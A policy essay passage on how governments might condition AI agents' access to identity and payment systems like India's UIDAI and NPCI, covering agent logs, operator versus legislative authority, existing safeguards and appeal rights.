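Singapore launched a contact-tracing app called TraceTogether in March 2020 and assured people it would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, the government disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime.

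An AI agent's log could reveal much more than a list of nearby phones. Meera's log would show which medicines she buys, which causes she supports and what she asked the agent to do. If NPCI collected every agent's full log, it would know far more about people's lives than UIDAI learns from identity checks.

NPCI does not need to hold the log to investigate. The defenders' best argument is that without a log nobody can establish why an agent paid a forged bill, but the AI company could keep the log, hand over the relevant entries after a complaint, and delete the rest after a fixed period. TraceTogether deleted its data after 25 days, which limited what the police could get even before the law changed.

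### Speed and technical knowledge

Operators can act much faster than legislatures. Brazil's central bank capped transfers within days of the last big theft in 2025, while India's government has yet to publish its consultation paper on an AI law. Operators also understand their own systems better than members of parliament do. iSPIRT argues that well-designed public technology should make regulators more effective as well as help innovators.

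This is a strong argument for letting NPCI suspend an agent that is paying forged bills today, but a weaker one for letting it decide permanently what counts as a safe AI system. Its staff know about payment fraud, but that does not qualify them to judge medical advice. According to CAG, UIDAI had only 349 staff in March 2021, most of them on loan from other parts of government or supplied by contractors. The Gemini case also shows that officials can make mistakes just as quickly.

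A compromise would let an operator impose an emergency condition for, say, 90 days. The condition would then lapse unless a regulator with legal authority over AI had confirmed it.

### Which safeguards already exist?

Several countries already have parts of what would be needed:

| Safeguard | Nearest example in force | What is missing for AI services |
|---|---|---|
| A statute defines the standard | India's Aadhaar Act limits UIDAI's admission standards to privacy and security | A legal standard for how an AI system behaves |
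| A separate body assesses safety | Australia requires an independent security report for full accreditation | An assessor of AI behaviour |
| The operator publishes its reasons | The EU publishes what each company will use the identity wallet for. UIDAI gives a refused company its grounds | Public reasons for refusals |
| A refused service can appeal | An Australian tribunal can review a refusal of accreditation | An equivalent for UIDAI and NPCI |
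| Limits on logs | India's Supreme Court limited how long UIDAI may keep records of identity checks | A limit for AI agents' logs |
| Expiry dates | UIDAI's registrations of offline verifiers last two years at first | An expiry date for the condition itself |

No country is known to make access to an identity or payment system depend on a test of AI behaviour, so none of these safeguards yet applies to such a test.

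The United Nations' *Universal Digital Public Infrastructure Safeguards Framework* (2024) offers governments 18 principles, including upholding the rule of law, transparency and effective remedies. It is a useful checklist for drafting access conditions, but it is voluntary, so a government can endorse it without creating a tribunal or publishing any refusals.

IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, wants more fundamental changes. Its *Recovering the ‘Public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025) argues that private companies capture most of the benefits of India's systems while citizens have little say in them. The group wants public bodies to disclose their data-sharing partnerships without being asked. It also favours conditions on access to state data exchanges, mainly to stop a few companies from profiting from everyone's data. A government that adopted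 this approach might ask an AI company to share its gains as well as pass a safety test.

The group also proposes a "citizen data statement", which would list every use of a person's data, much as a bank statement lists transactions. This would help Meera discover misuse, but somebody would first have to compile a record of everything she does. Her phone could hold the statement, so that neither UIDAI nor NPCI had a copy.

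An appeal would probably help refused companies most, because it would force the operator to defend its reasons to someone else. It would have to be quick, since the Pune start-up could run out of money while waiting for a hearing. The tribunal would also need the power to let the start-up operate in the meantime, with a low spending limit.
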